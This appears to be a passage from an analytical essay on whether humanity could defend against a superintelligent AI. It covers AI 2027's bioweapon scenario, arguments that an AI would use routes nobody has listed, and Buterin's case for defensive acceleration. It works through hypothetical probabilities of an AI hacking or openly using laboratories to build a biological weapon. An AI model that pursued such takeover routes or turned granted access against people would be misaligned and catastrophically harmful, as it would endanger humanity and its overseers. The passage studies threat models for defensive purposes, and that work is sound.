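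Demski also objects that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any that people can describe. If so, showing that a particular biological attack would fail is only weak evidence that humanity would survive. Another commenter adds that AI 2027 uses a biological weapon because readers can easily imagine one, and that its writers can't be expected to think like a superintelligence.

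Suppose an AI has three listed routes and one unlisted route, all independent and each with a 50% chance of success. If it tries them all, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Defences that cut the chance of success on each listed route to 5% reduce this to 57%. But if the AI makes only one attempt and knows which route is best, its chance stays at 50%, because it uses the unlisted route.

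Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the pessimistic view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* describe trying to counter, contain or keep up with a superintelligence as dicey. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's first explicit premise is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. Soares left this premise unstated in his 2022 list of conditions for survival. A review in Lawfare counts it among the questions the book doesn't settle.

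The argument that an AI could use routes nobody has listed is strongest if the AI is far more capable than everyone else. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that the argument then becomes largely a claim about the size of that gap. Friendly AIs of similar ability might find the unlisted routes first, but only if people have built such AIs and can trust them. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* suggests that defenders would need broadly the same range of capabilities as the AI they oppose, though it offers analogies for this rather than a full argument.

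Some defences don't require anyone to predict the exact attack. An air filter can remove a virus that nobody has seen before, and a secure factory can block unauthorised commands whatever their purpose. But these measures only help if the attack uses the air or the factory. Defenders would do best to protect steps that many possible plans share, such as gaining control of robots and computing power. An AI that already runs the robots and computers with official permission, though, has completed those steps.

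### Whether one strong defence makes up for a weak one

In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host raised computer scientist Wei Dai's argument that advanced AI would speed up research in every field, and that a decisive advantage for attackers in just one might be enough to cause extinction. Buterin replied that strength in some domains can make up for weakness in others. Cannons made castles far less useful, but he thinks it is unclear whether warfare as a whole now favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

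A commenter on the interview's Effective Altruism Forum page, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, asked how strong defences in one area would compensate for weak defences in another. Secure computers don't seem to make up for weak defences against disease, or vice versa. The commenter added that physical warfare today greatly favours attackers if one counts nuclear weapons.

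A strong defence in one domain can make up for a weak defence in another when an attacker has to get through both. An island with a strong navy could manage with weak castle walls, because an army with cannons still had to reach the castle. Suppose that an AI can make a biological weapon only by hacking a laboratory, that the hack works half the time, and that the weapon then gets past the defences against disease 80% of the time. The attack succeeds 40% of the time, and perfect computer security would reduce that to zero.

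If the AI can use a laboratory openly, it doesn't need to hack one, so it succeeds 80% of the time however secure the computers are. AI 2027 is closer to this case because people in it have willingly let the AIs run research and industry. Computer security would still help keep sensors, hospitals and communications working during an attack, which might save many lives, but it would not close the biological route. Buterin's reply is right about domains that lie on the same route, while the commenter is right about separate routes that are each enough for catastrophe.

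Biology may also be harder to defend than software. The interview's host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that developers can change almost any part of a program to remove a flaw, but nobody can quickly rewrite the human body. Buterin would protect people with external barriers, such as air filters and AI that screens what they read. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes a similar hope from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who writes that attackers have an advantage in biology but that future technology might shift the balance towards defence. The same post mentions Rosalind Biodefense, an OpenAI project that aims to speed up this kind of work and, if it succeeds, would strengthen defences where secure software helps least.
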